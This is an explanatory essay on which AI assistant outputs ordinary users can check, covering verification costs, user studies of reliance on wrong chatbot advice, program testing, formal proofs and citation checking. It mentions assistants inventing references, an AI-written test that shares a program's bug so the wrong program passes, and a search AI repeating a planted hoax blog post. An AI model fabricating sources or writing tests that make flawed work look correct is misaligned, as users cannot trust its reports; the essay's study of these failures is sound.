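# Which AI outputs ordinary users can verify, and which they cannot

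## What it takes to check an AI answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write and translate text, summarise documents and give advice in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Such a model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one, and researchers call plausible but false output a hallucination. According to survey figures in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), about a tenth of the world's adults use ChatGPT at least weekly, and one in four queries is a request for information.

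Providers commonly warn that the assistant can be wrong and that users should check its answers, but users cannot always do so. Anyone can test whether a spreadsheet formula adds up a column. For other answers, the evidence may be behind a paywall, take years of training to understand, or not exist anywhere a user could look. The law partly determines who bears the loss from an unchecked error. A Canadian tribunal, for example, has held an airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information.

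### Verification, plausibility and correctness

Verification means testing an answer against evidence that does not depend on the assistant that gave it. A traveller can confirm a departure time in the railway's own timetable, and a cook can use a thermometer to check that a roast is done. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of user studies, defines the term similarly, as checking a response against one or more other sources.

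People often save effort by judging whether an answer sounds right, without consulting independent evidence. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which several participants thought a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". Such plausibility judgements have some value, since a reader who knows the subject will notice an absurd figure or a contradiction and may then look it up. But they are a weak substitute for looking it up, because language models are good at producing text that sounds right. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports an early 2023 audit of four search engines that wrote their own answers with citations. The responses that human raters found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Those systems are old now,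 but the result is a reason to check even answers that seem helpful.

If a user asks an assistant "are you sure?" and it repeats its answer, the agreement adds little evidence, because both replies come from the same model, with the same gaps in what it learned. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue more broadly in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both systems share blind spots. Asking again does help if the assistant gives a source and the user checks the answer by reading it. An assistant from another company may make some of the same errors, but Yazan and colleagues found that participants who consulted an additional AI source were more often right, while web search brought no such gain. The more a second assistant's mistakes differ from the first one's, the more its answer counts as independent evidence.

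Many answers are correct even though nobody has checked them, and a careless check can pass a wrong one. Liu and colleagues call an answer verifiable when its sources support every statement in it. Such an answer is easier to check, but it can still be false because the page it cites may be mistaken or out of date.

### Can it be checked, does anyone check it, does the check work

Arguments about AI errors often conflate three situations: the user never checks an answer that could be checked, the user checks diligently but misses the error, or the user has good reason to doubt the answer but no way to test it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to check it, checking it successfully, and relying on it. All 18 studies in their review look at reliance in some form, but six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When an experiment shows that people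 followed bad advice, it is therefore often unclear whether they didn't doubt it, didn't check it, or checked it and found no error.

Two rates describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the check exposes, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it leads the user to reject. Suppose ten answers in a hundred are wrong. A check that exposes eight of them has a detection rate of 80%. If it also leads the user to reject nine of the ninety correct answers, its false alarm rate is 10%. Checking can also make a user's judgment worse. In five experiments on false news, summarised by Yazan and colleagues, searching online to evaluate a false or misleading article raised the probability of rating it as true by 18 to 22%.

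Overreliance means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that both are behaviors. Trust is a state of mind, and a user short of time may accept an answer without much trusting it.

Under these definitions, whether reliance counts as appropriate or as overreliance depends on the outcome of the decision. Fok and Weld (2023) object to this in *In Search of Verifiability*. Suppose two loan applications have identical details and the AI recommends approving both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Following the recommendation was then appropriate in the first case and overreliance in the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge the strategy, so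 that relying on the AI is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026), which simulates a population of users, includes a calculation that shows how far the two standards can diverge. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and a partly right answer counts as half an error. If accepting its answers unchecked is the best available option, a perfectly informed user will accept them all and still score 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15 on overreliance. The outcome definition is still the useful one for reading user studies, because outcomes are easiest for researchers to measure, but an accepted error is not necessarily the user's mistake.

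### When a check is feasible

A user can feasibly check an AI answer when they can reach the evidence, they are competent to read it, and the check is worth the time and effort. Psychologists who study group problem-solving identified similar requirements. As Fok and Weld summarise them, a group can recognise a correct solution if its members share a language or system of rules, have enough information, and know enough to accept the right answer when they see it. The member who solved the problem also needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution. That member does much of the work of proving the answer, whereas the user of an AI assistant has to check it alone or with help from the system whose answer is in doubt.

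Reaching the evidence is harder for some people than for others. According to *Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of the hidden work that AI leaves to its users, checking is slower and more difficult in low-resource settings partly because of patchy internet connections, scarce local reference sources, paywalled journals and databases, and the price of mobile data. Evidence can also go out of date. A quiz question in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment but had changed to Guyana by the end of that November.

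Checking an answer also requires the competence to judge the evidence. A patient can read the same treatment guideline as a doctor and not know whether it applies to someone with two other illnesses. Even evidence that is easy to read may not settle the question. Fok and Weld compare two cases in which an AI highlights a passage to support its answer. A sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but praise for a film's special effects does not confirm that a review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

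Checking an answer can take far less work than producing it. Wei's blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to catch on, since a person can judge their output in seconds. However, only one of the possible answers to a question may be easy to check. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the route, anyone can confirm the claim by tracing the line. If the route runs through a wall, the user learns only that this route fails, and another may exist.

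### A precedent from economics

Economists studied goods whose quality buyers cannot check long before AI assistants existed. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before the purchase, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer can judge only by using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Standard examples of credence goods are car repairs, taxi rides in a strange city and medical treatment. After a car repair, the customer can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

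AI outputs vary in the same way. A user can test a spreadsheet formula on a column with a known total before relying on it. A user can judge a recipe after eating the dish. Someone who follows advice to settle a dispute out of court sees how the settlement turned out but never learns what a trial would have brought. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), which reports experiments with language models in markets of this kind, observes that when consumers use an assistant as their main source of expert knowledge, the assistant itself becomes an expert whose expertise they cannot adequately evaluate.

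*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the old advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The part proves that the mechanic changed something, but only a customer who can recognise a worn part can tell whether the change was necessary. Similarly, anyone can see that a source cited in an AI answer exists, but it takes a competent reader to see whether it supports the claim. Whether something is a credence good therefore depends on the buyer as well as the product, and medical advice may not be one for a patient with medical training.

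In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, experts treat their customers honestly if three conditions hold. One is that customers can verify which treatment they received or, failing that, that a liability rule protects them against an inadequate one. An assistant that gives uncheckable advice under a disclaimer may leave its user with neither protection. The parallel is limited because this literature is about sellers who gain by cheating, whereas nobody profits from an assistant's mistake about a train time. Billing is closer to the original problem. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that companies selling access to language models have significant incentives to exploit what their buyers cannot verify.

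### Six classes of output

Sorting by checkability gives six classes, which run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Class | Everyday example | What a check consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Directly testable results | A formula that should add up a column | Running it and looking at the result |
| Facts with a source | A pharmacy's holiday opening hours | Looking at the pharmacy's own notice |
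| Summaries and translations | A one-paragraph summary of a lease | Comparing it with the lease |
| Expert advice and predictions | Whether a rash can wait until Monday | Asking a professional, or waiting for the outcome |
| Self-reports | "I searched the web before answering" | Finding a record outside the assistant's own account, if one exists |
| Aggregate properties | Whether men and women get different salary advice | Comparing many replies |

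A self-report is what an assistant says about its own reasons, confidence, actions or data handling. An aggregate property is a feature of the system, such as bias, that shows only across many outputs. Self-reports resemble what economists call unverifiable information. The Overcoming Bias post *What Info Is Verifiable?* contrasts whether it rains tomorrow, which an insurance contract can refer to and a court can establish, with whether a person feels discouraged tomorrow, which no contract can use. Some self-reports are closer to the rain example, such as a claim to have searched the web, because a search can leave a record. Others, such as how confident the assistant says it "feels", are closer to the discouragement example.

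Within each class, some outputs are much harder to check than others. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale to rate the effort needed to verify news-style articles, from those with claims a reader could debunk within a minute to those with several claims that require experts and may be partly impossible to verify. Facts with a source can fall anywhere on such a scale, from a museum's closing day at the bottom to a casualty figure from a war zone near the top.

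A single reply can also contain several classes of output. Suppose a traveller pastes in a hotel's booking terms, written in Portuguese, and asks an assistant to plan a weekend in Lisbon. The reply includes a link for buying train tickets, which the traveller can test by clicking it. It lists a museum as closed on Mondays, which the traveller can check on the museum's website in a minute. According to the reply, the booking terms allow free cancellation up to 48 hours before arrival. The traveller has the original terms but cannot read them, so checking this translation requires a Portuguese speaker or an email to the hotel.

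The assistant also says that forty minutes is enough to change planes on the way home. This is a prediction. The airport may publish a minimum connection time, but whether forty minutes will be enough that Sunday depends on queues and delays that nobody knows about yet. The assistant adds that it consulted today's timetable. This is a self-report, and an ordinary chat window may give the traveller no way to confirm it. The assistant also recommends a hotel in a large chain. The traveller can look up the price and reviews, but can't tell from one recommendation whether the assistant steers people towards large chains, because that is an aggregate property of its answers.

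All six statements have the same tone, but the easiest one to confirm is not the one with the most money at stake. Verifying the museum's hours tells the traveller very little about the cancellation terms. Checking the whole answer therefore involves several separate tasks. This traveller can do two of them immediately, one with help, and the rest only in part or not at all.

### When a check pays

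Nobody can check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. A user has to choose, and expected costs and benefits give a rule for choosing. A check pays when

error probability × detection rate × loss avoided > cost of checking + expected cost of false alarms.

The last term is the probability that the answer is correct, times the false alarm rate, times the cost of rejecting a correct answer.

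In an illustrative example, with figures not drawn from any study, an AI answer has a 9% chance of being wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and a missed error costs the user $20. The expected benefit of checking is 0.09 × 0.8 × $20 = $1.44. If the check takes five minutes and the user's time is worth $15 an hour, it costs $1.25, so the user gains only 19 cents by checking. If the check also flags 5% of correct answers as wrong, and each false alarm costs $5 in needless searching, the expected cost rises by 0.91 × 0.05 × $5, or about $0.23, since 91% of answers are correct. The total cost is then about $1.48, which exceeds the $1.44 benefit, so the check is no longer worth doing.

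The result is sensitive to the stakes. With a loss of $200 instead of $20, the expected benefit is $14.40, enough to justify most of an hour. The result is just as sensitive to the user's competence. If the detection rate falls from 80% to 30%, the original $20 loss justifies only about two minutes, and less once false alarms are counted. Checking can also leave the user worse off when the assistant is seldom wrong. With the original loss and detection rate but an error probability of 1%, the benefit shrinks to 16 cents while false alarms cost about 25 cents, so the check would be a net loss even if it took no time. Only about one in seven of the answers it led the user to reject would be wrong. As errors become rarer, a check needs a lower false alarm rate to be worth making, unless the stakes rise too.

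Biswas uses a formal relative of this rule. The simulated users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. Leaving aside partly right answers, verifying beats accepting when

P(wrong) × *e* × *p* > *c*,

where *e* is the probability of detecting a wrong answer, *p* is the user's chance of solving the task unaided, and *c* is the cost of verifying. There is no term for false alarms, but *p* adds something the simpler rule hides inside "loss avoided". Discovering that an answer is wrong is worth little to a person who cannot then find the right one. Difficulty also works against the user three times over in this model, since on harder tasks the AI is less often right, errors are harder to detect and checking costs more.

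Evidence is mixed on whether people behave as if they followed such a rule. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Overreliance fell when the explanation became easier to check and when a correct answer earned more money. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes but reduced overreliance on harder ones, where checking them saved more effort. This is roughly what we would expect if people weighed the effort of checking against its benefits. Yazan and colleagues let 199 participants consult any source and found instead that the decision to check depended mainly on users' existing attitudes, such as their prior trust in chatbots, and much less on the particular answer.

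The two results may be compatible. People can feel how much effort a check takes and can see what a correct answer is worth, but they can't directly see how likely the answer is to be wrong, so they rely on their general impression of the technology. Correcting that impression requires checking. In Biswas's model, users learn the AI's true quality only when they verify its answers. Unchecked use gives them a noisier, overly favorable signal, so a person who never checks is unlikely to find out that checking would have been worthwhile.

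The rule also depends on whose losses are counted. Someone who forwards an unchecked dosage to a relative saves the five minutes a check would take, but the relative bears the risk. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to act similarly, because deploying unverified AI systems can be profitable as long as others bear part of the damage.

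## Answers a user can test directly

Users can check some outputs using only the request and the reply. Someone who asks for a product description in three bullet points and under 100 words can count both. Someone who asks for a program that renames holiday photos by date can run it on a copy of the folder and look at the file names. Checking a spreadsheet formula or the solution to a puzzle takes a little recomputing. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026), a blog post on when checking is easy, also includes web links, since clicking on one shows whether the page exists.

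A user who wants an email that sounds polite to them can test this by reading it, because their own impression is the evidence. A similar impression that an answer sounds plausible is only weak evidence about a fact such as a museum's opening hours. The user can only predict how the recipient will take the email, and cannot judge its tone at all without being able to read its language.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

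Checking a solution can be easier than finding one, because the checker tests a single candidate while the solver may have to try many. A sudoku has 81 cells, and the solver must fill the empty ones so that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. If 30 digits are already printed, there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill the other 51 cells, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸. Logic eliminates nearly all of them, but the puzzle is hard because the solver has to work through that logic. A person checking a finished grid goes through the 27 rows, columns and boxes once and then compares the grid with the printed digits. This takes a few minutes and no skill at solving sudokus.

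A user checking a sudoku solution has to test all nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. A grid with the digits 1 to 9 in order in every row passes every row test but fails every column test. A grid can also pass all 27 tests and still be wrong, if the assistant changed one of the printed digits and solved a different puzzle.

Factorisation is also harder to do than to check. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, a person could divide by each prime in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would reach 83 on the 23rd attempt. Checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. According to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), checking the factors of the product of two 1,000-digit primes takes a split second, while finding them is practically impossible. Nobody has yet proved whether every problem whose solutions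 can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which is the P versus NP question.

Checking an answer can take as much work as producing it, or more. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, even a hard competition problem takes only a moment to mark.

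Claims that no solution exists are usually harder to check, because the user cannot tell whether the assistant looked hard enough. Sometimes the assistant can give a short proof of impossibility, which mathematicians call a certificate of infeasibility. For example, if it says that no staff rota satisfies everybody's requests because Saturday needs three people and only two are free, the manager can confirm that from the list of requests.

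### The bat and the ball

The usual way to check the solution to an equation is to substitute it back into the original conditions. A well-known puzzle shows how easy this can be and how often people fail to do it. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball.

The tempting answer is 10 cents. There are two ways to test it, depending on which condition the user starts from.

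| Price of ball | Price of bat | Total (should be $1.10) | Difference (should be $1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $1.00 | $1.10 | 90 cents |
| 10 cents | $1.10 | $1.20 | $1.00 |
| 5 cents | $1.05 | $1.10 | $1.00 |

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If an AI says the ball costs 10 cents, a user can reject the answer with one subtraction, because the bat would then cost $1.00, only 90 cents more than the ball. A price of 5 cents meets both conditions. Algebra gives the same result: if the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10, so *x* = 0.05. The user doesn't need the algebra to reject 10 cents.

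Most of the difficulty seems to be in thinking to do that subtraction. The psychologists Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick ran 59 studies, mostly on this problem. When they told online participants that 10 cents was wrong, nearly half still gave that answer, according to Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. Another version multiplied the prices by 100 and asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5. Most still answered $10, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023).

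CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts* describes a further experiment that comes closer to isolating the cause. Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball $10, and asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone thought they did. Another group first tried to solve the puzzle, and most arrived at those same two prices. When the researchers asked this group the same question, three-quarters tried to argue that the difference was $100. People can do the arithmetic, but having produced the wrong answer themselves seems to make them worse at checking it.

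This could be good news for AI users, who receive answers they did not produce. But an assistant doesn't usually ask its user whether $100 and $10 differ by $100. It gives an answer and an explanation, and the user has to think of the test.

### What people do with a chatbot's wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026) put people in roughly this position in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in all. Each participant tried seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball puzzle. Every problem had a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that took some thought.

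Most participants had a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to the problem and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The model is old now, but this matters little because the researchers decided when it would be wrong.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked on problems in a laboratory, a third of them without a chatbot. The others consulted their chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. In the third experiment, 450 people took part online, and about half of them could earn money for correct answers and found out after each problem whether they had got it right. The table compares the results.

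| Group | Solved without chatbot | Solved, chatbot right | Solved, chatbot wrong | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The last two columns count only problems on which the participant consulted the chatbot. Across all three experiments combined, participants followed wrong advice less often, in 73.2% of cases. They rejected it and found the correct answer in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong in 7.1%.

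Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, participants with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those without, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it.

Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about it. The data only partly support the name, because the researchers counted every case of following wrong advice as surrender without observing how participants reached their answers. They would have counted a participant who worked on a problem, reached the tempting wrong answer alone and then found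 that the chatbot agreed.

There must have been many such people, because participants without a chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong. The drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, or 14.3 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm. Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the problems where it was set to be wrong. If it made no difference on the others, the wrong advice reduced correct answers by about 14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 per hundred consultations. On this rough estimate, only about a third of the wrong answers that people accepted replaced a correct one. That is still a large effect for an error that people could often catch with a moment's arithmetic.

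The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per problem. In the pooled analysis, people under this time limit rejected wrong advice and found the correct answer in 6.2% of cases. In another 13.8%, they rejected it but still answered incorrectly. Noticing an error helps little without enough time to solve the problem. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and those who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence were less likely to.

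### Would people check if more were at stake?

These experiments may exaggerate the problem. The puzzles are designed to mislead, the chatbot was wrong half the time, and participants in the first experiment lost nothing if they made a mistake. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" but did not fully map how people use AI elsewhere.

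The point about stakes is partly right. In the third experiment, each correct answer earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery. With this payment and the feedback, people rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, up from 20.0%, and 7.8% of the right ones, down from 12.4%. They had therefore become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

Even so, they followed most of the wrong advice. They solved 45.5% of problems when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% without a chatbot. That gap of about 19 points is, if anything, larger than the gap of about 12 points in the unpaid group. Payment and feedback improved people's reasoning in general, but there is no sign that they reduced the harm from wrong advice.

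Suppose substituting an answer takes ten seconds and exposes 80% of errors, and the user can then find the right answer. With 20 cents at stake and half of the answers wrong, the expected gain from checking is 0.5 × 0.8 × $0.20 = 8 cents, while ten seconds cost about 4 cents at $15 an hour. Checking is worth slightly more than the time it takes, but the participants didn't know how often the chatbot was wrong. Unpaid participants had no money to gain, so those who skipped the check may simply have been saving effort. The 80% is not an estimate of what people do with a mortgage calculation.

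Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, their experiment can't show which of the two helped. Other experiments tested them separately, on different questions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about small visual details in films and supplied AI advice that was almost always wrong. In three of their experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. Among people with access to the AI, this incentive raised the share of correct answers from 10% to 17%, 11% to 16% and 7% to 14%. Money alone helped a little, but participants who had forgotten a detail, such as the colour of a uniform, had no way to check the advice even if they doubted it.

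Feedback made a larger difference in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed questions about physics, probability and logic with an AI assistant, which in one condition always argued for the wrong answer. This assistant persuaded them 21% of the time when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they didn't. Without feedback, an assistant that was always right did no better, at 38%.

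Jones and colleagues note that such feedback is unavailable in many areas of life, but users can produce it themselves when they can test an output directly. Someone who tries a formula on a column with a known total learns immediately whether the assistant was right, and after several such tests has some evidence about how good the assistant is at formulas. This feedback is probably a better reason to make a habit of testing than any single error a test catches.

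### When a program passes every test

A user can test a program by running it, but usually tries only a few inputs before relying on it for others. Suppose an assistant writes a program that identifies leap years by checking only whether the year is divisible by four. This gives the right result for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a user who tries the birth years of people they know will probably find no mistake. The program fails for 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Only a user who already knows that rule has a particular reason to test 2100.

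Ordinary testing is also likely to miss rare failures. If a formula goes wrong on one input in a thousand, and the user tests it on 20 inputs picked at random, it will pass all 20 tests about 98% of the time. If the user then copies it down a column of 1,000 similar rows, there is a 63% chance that at least one row will be wrong. Testing awkward inputs, such as a blank cell, a zero, a negative number or a duplicate name, usually reveals more errors than testing additional typical ones. In Excel, for example, a SUM over a range of cells skips any number stored as text, so a formula that is correct for the test data can leave an invoice out of the real total.

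Wei gives a website like Instagram as an example of something that takes engineers years to write but that any layperson can quickly check. A layperson can check what appears on the screen, such as whether photos load and comments appear, but it generally takes an expert to find security flaws that would let a stranger see private photos or comments.

Programmers deal with part of this problem by writing many small automatic tests, and Wei observes that with enough of them, any proposed program can be checked quickly. An AI can write the tests too. *LLM's Verification Problem* suggests that this allows larger systems to be verified almost automatically, "to an extent". But a model that wrongly takes every fourth year to be a leap year may write a test that expects 2100 to be one. A program with the same mistake will then pass, and the error will look correct.

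A report that a program is broken is much easier to check than a report that it works. One failed run proves a fault, but no number of successful runs can rule out a failure on an untried input. Suppose a user asks a second assistant for an input on which the program fails, and it answers 2100. The user can run the program on 2100 and check the result against a calendar. If the assistant finds no such input, the user has learned much less.

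### When a computer has checked the proof

Mathematical proofs can avoid this difficulty because a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. Checking a long proof by reading it takes expertise and time, but software called a proof assistant can check each step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed rules of logic. *LLM's Verification Problem* names one such system, Lean, as a way to verify AI-generated proofs. If an AI writes a proof in Lean and the software accepts it, a user can treat the reasoning as correct for practical purposes, and can rerun the check without understanding the proof.

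The check establishes only that the proof proves the formal statement. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement means what people think it means. Suppose an assistant translates the bat-and-ball puzzle to say that the bat costs 100 cents and that the bat and ball together cost 110 cents. It then proves that the ball costs 10 cents. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because the conclusion follows from those conditions. The mistake is in the translation, which turned "costs $1.00 more than the ball" into "costs $1.00".

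In that case, anyone who compares the two versions can spot the error. In real mathematics, the error may be a single symbol. One way to state that there are infinitely many primes is that for every number *n*, there is a number *p* such that *p* is prime **and** *p* is greater than *n*. Changing the "and" to an "if" gives a different statement: for every *n*, there is a *p* such that **if** *p* is prime, then *p* is greater than *n*. This is trivially true because *p* can be 4, which is not prime, so the condition never applies. Lean would accept a very short proof of the second statement, even in a file titled "There are infinitely many primes".

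A user has to check the definitions as carefully as the statement itself. In Lean's standard mathematical library, dividing by zero gives zero, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives zero when both are natural numbers. These conventions are deliberate and well documented, but a reader who doesn't know them could misread a theorem that depends on them.

Formal checking still saves a lot of work, because the statement and its definitions are often far shorter than the proof. A mathematician in the right field may be able to read them in an afternoon, while the proof would have taken months. A person without that training can confirm on their own laptop that the proof is valid, but they have to trust someone else's explanation of what it proves.

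## Facts that can be looked up

Users can check a fact such as the year a museum opened by finding a source outside the chat, whereas a finished sudoku contains almost everything they need to check it. They can check names, prices, quotations and references to books, articles or court cases the same way, as long as a public source exists. They don't need to know the answer or be able to work it out, but they do need to find the right source and understand it.

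A single source is sometimes enough to confirm a fact. A cinema sets its ticket prices, so its booking page is the best evidence of what they are. Sources that only report a fact can get it wrong. A website that attributes a remark to Winston Churchill may have copied it from another website, so the user may have to look for the original speech or letter.

### Checking a citation step by step

Many assistants now link to their sources, so the obvious check is to follow the links. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times article from 2026, gives an example. A tester asked Google when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary at the top of its search results, gave the year as 1987 and linked to three pages. One was a Facebook page where Marley's daughter had posted photos of a visit, with no opening date.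 Another was a travel blog with inexact information. The last was a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, as the Jamaican newspaper the Daily Gleaner reported the next day.

All three links worked, but none settled the question. A full check has five steps. The times below are rough estimates for someone used to searching the web.

| Question | How to answer it | Time | Can a layperson do it? |
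|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search for its exact title or reference number | Under a minute | Yes |
| Does it open? | Click the link | Seconds | Yes, unless there is a paywall |
| Does it contain the claim? | Find the passage and read around it | A few minutes for a web page, an hour or more for a technical paper | Usually, if the text is not technical |
| Is it reliable? | Find out who published it and compare an unrelated source | Five to ten minutes | Partly |
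| Is it current? | Look for a date and a later version | A minute or two | Usually, but less often in law or medicine |

Checking that a cited article exists is a necessary first step because a language model can invent a reference with a plausible author, title and journal. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use AI assistants for half an hour each on tasks from their own work. One participant, who was exploring a new research area, asked three times for sources and received invented references in perfect academic format. Tools that search a database of real articles before answering are much less likely to invent references. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, by Tay, cites a 2023 thesis which found that even early academic tools of this kind did not make up references.

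A source may not exist even if a search finds mentions of it. Tay warns that invented references have already spread across the web, where search tools can pick them up. In law, a search for an invented case may lead to a real decision in which a judge discusses the fake case. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal database Lexis has begun to add a notice to such decisions, warning that they refer to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

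Two of the 16 researchers found links to missing or wrong pages. If a link is dead, the page may only have moved, so the user can search for its title. Paywalls are a bigger obstacle because they often limit the user to an article's summary, which may omit the detail in question.

Most people use the browser's search function to check whether a page contains a claim. One researcher searched the original paper for "mind perception theory", a phrase copied from ChatGPT's answer, and found the passage only after deleting "theory". The same method failed for other participants because the assistant had paraphrased the source. A number or a proper name is a better search term because paraphrasing is less likely to change it. Several participants also found that sources with promising titles did not support the claim at all.

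Judging whether a source is reliable is harder. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about a made-up hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota and put himself at the top of a list of tech journalists who excelled at the sport. A day later, Google's AI-generated answer ranked him first and cited the championship. Anyone who followed the link would have found a real, recent page that matched the answer. Users could expose the hoax only by looking for a record of the championship from someone else. Google responded that most examples of this kind are searches people wouldn't actually make.

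A source can also be accurate when published but out of date when the user reads it. Old prices are easy to spot if the page has a date. But the text of a court decision does not change when a later court overturns it, so a reader can study the decision carefully and still not know it was overturned. Lawyers check this with a service called a citator. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that commercial citators come with paid research subscriptions, which many people without a lawyer cannot afford.

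### True answers and grounded answers

A grounded answer, whose cited sources support what it says, can still be false, and a true answer can be ungrounded.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The Marley museum opened in 1986, with a link to the Gleaner's report | Microscopic bees power computers, with a link to an April Fool's article |
| **Ungrounded** | The Marley museum opened in 1986, with a link to photos of someone's visit | There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, with a link to a list that includes him |

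AI systems actually gave both of the false answers. *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes an AI Overview that presented the bee satire as fact in February 2025, and the Yo-Yo Ma answer appeared in tests reported by the New York Times. Users who follow the link can see that the Yo-Yo Ma answer is wrong, but the link for the bee answer seems to confirm it unless they recognise the joke. The link for the true but ungrounded answer neither confirms nor refutes it.

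### How often do the sources support the answer?

The New York Times asked the AI start-up Oumi to measure both properties in Google's AI Overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when the overviews used the Gemini 2 model, and repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 85% | 91% |
| Ungrounded answers, as a share of accurate ones | 37% | 56% |
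| Both accurate and grounded, as a share of all answers | about 54% | about 40% |

The last row is the product of the other two: 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 0.54 and 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 0.40. Oumi's own figure for February is 39%. Users became less likely to get an accurate answer they could fully confirm from its links, even though Google's answers became more accurate overall.

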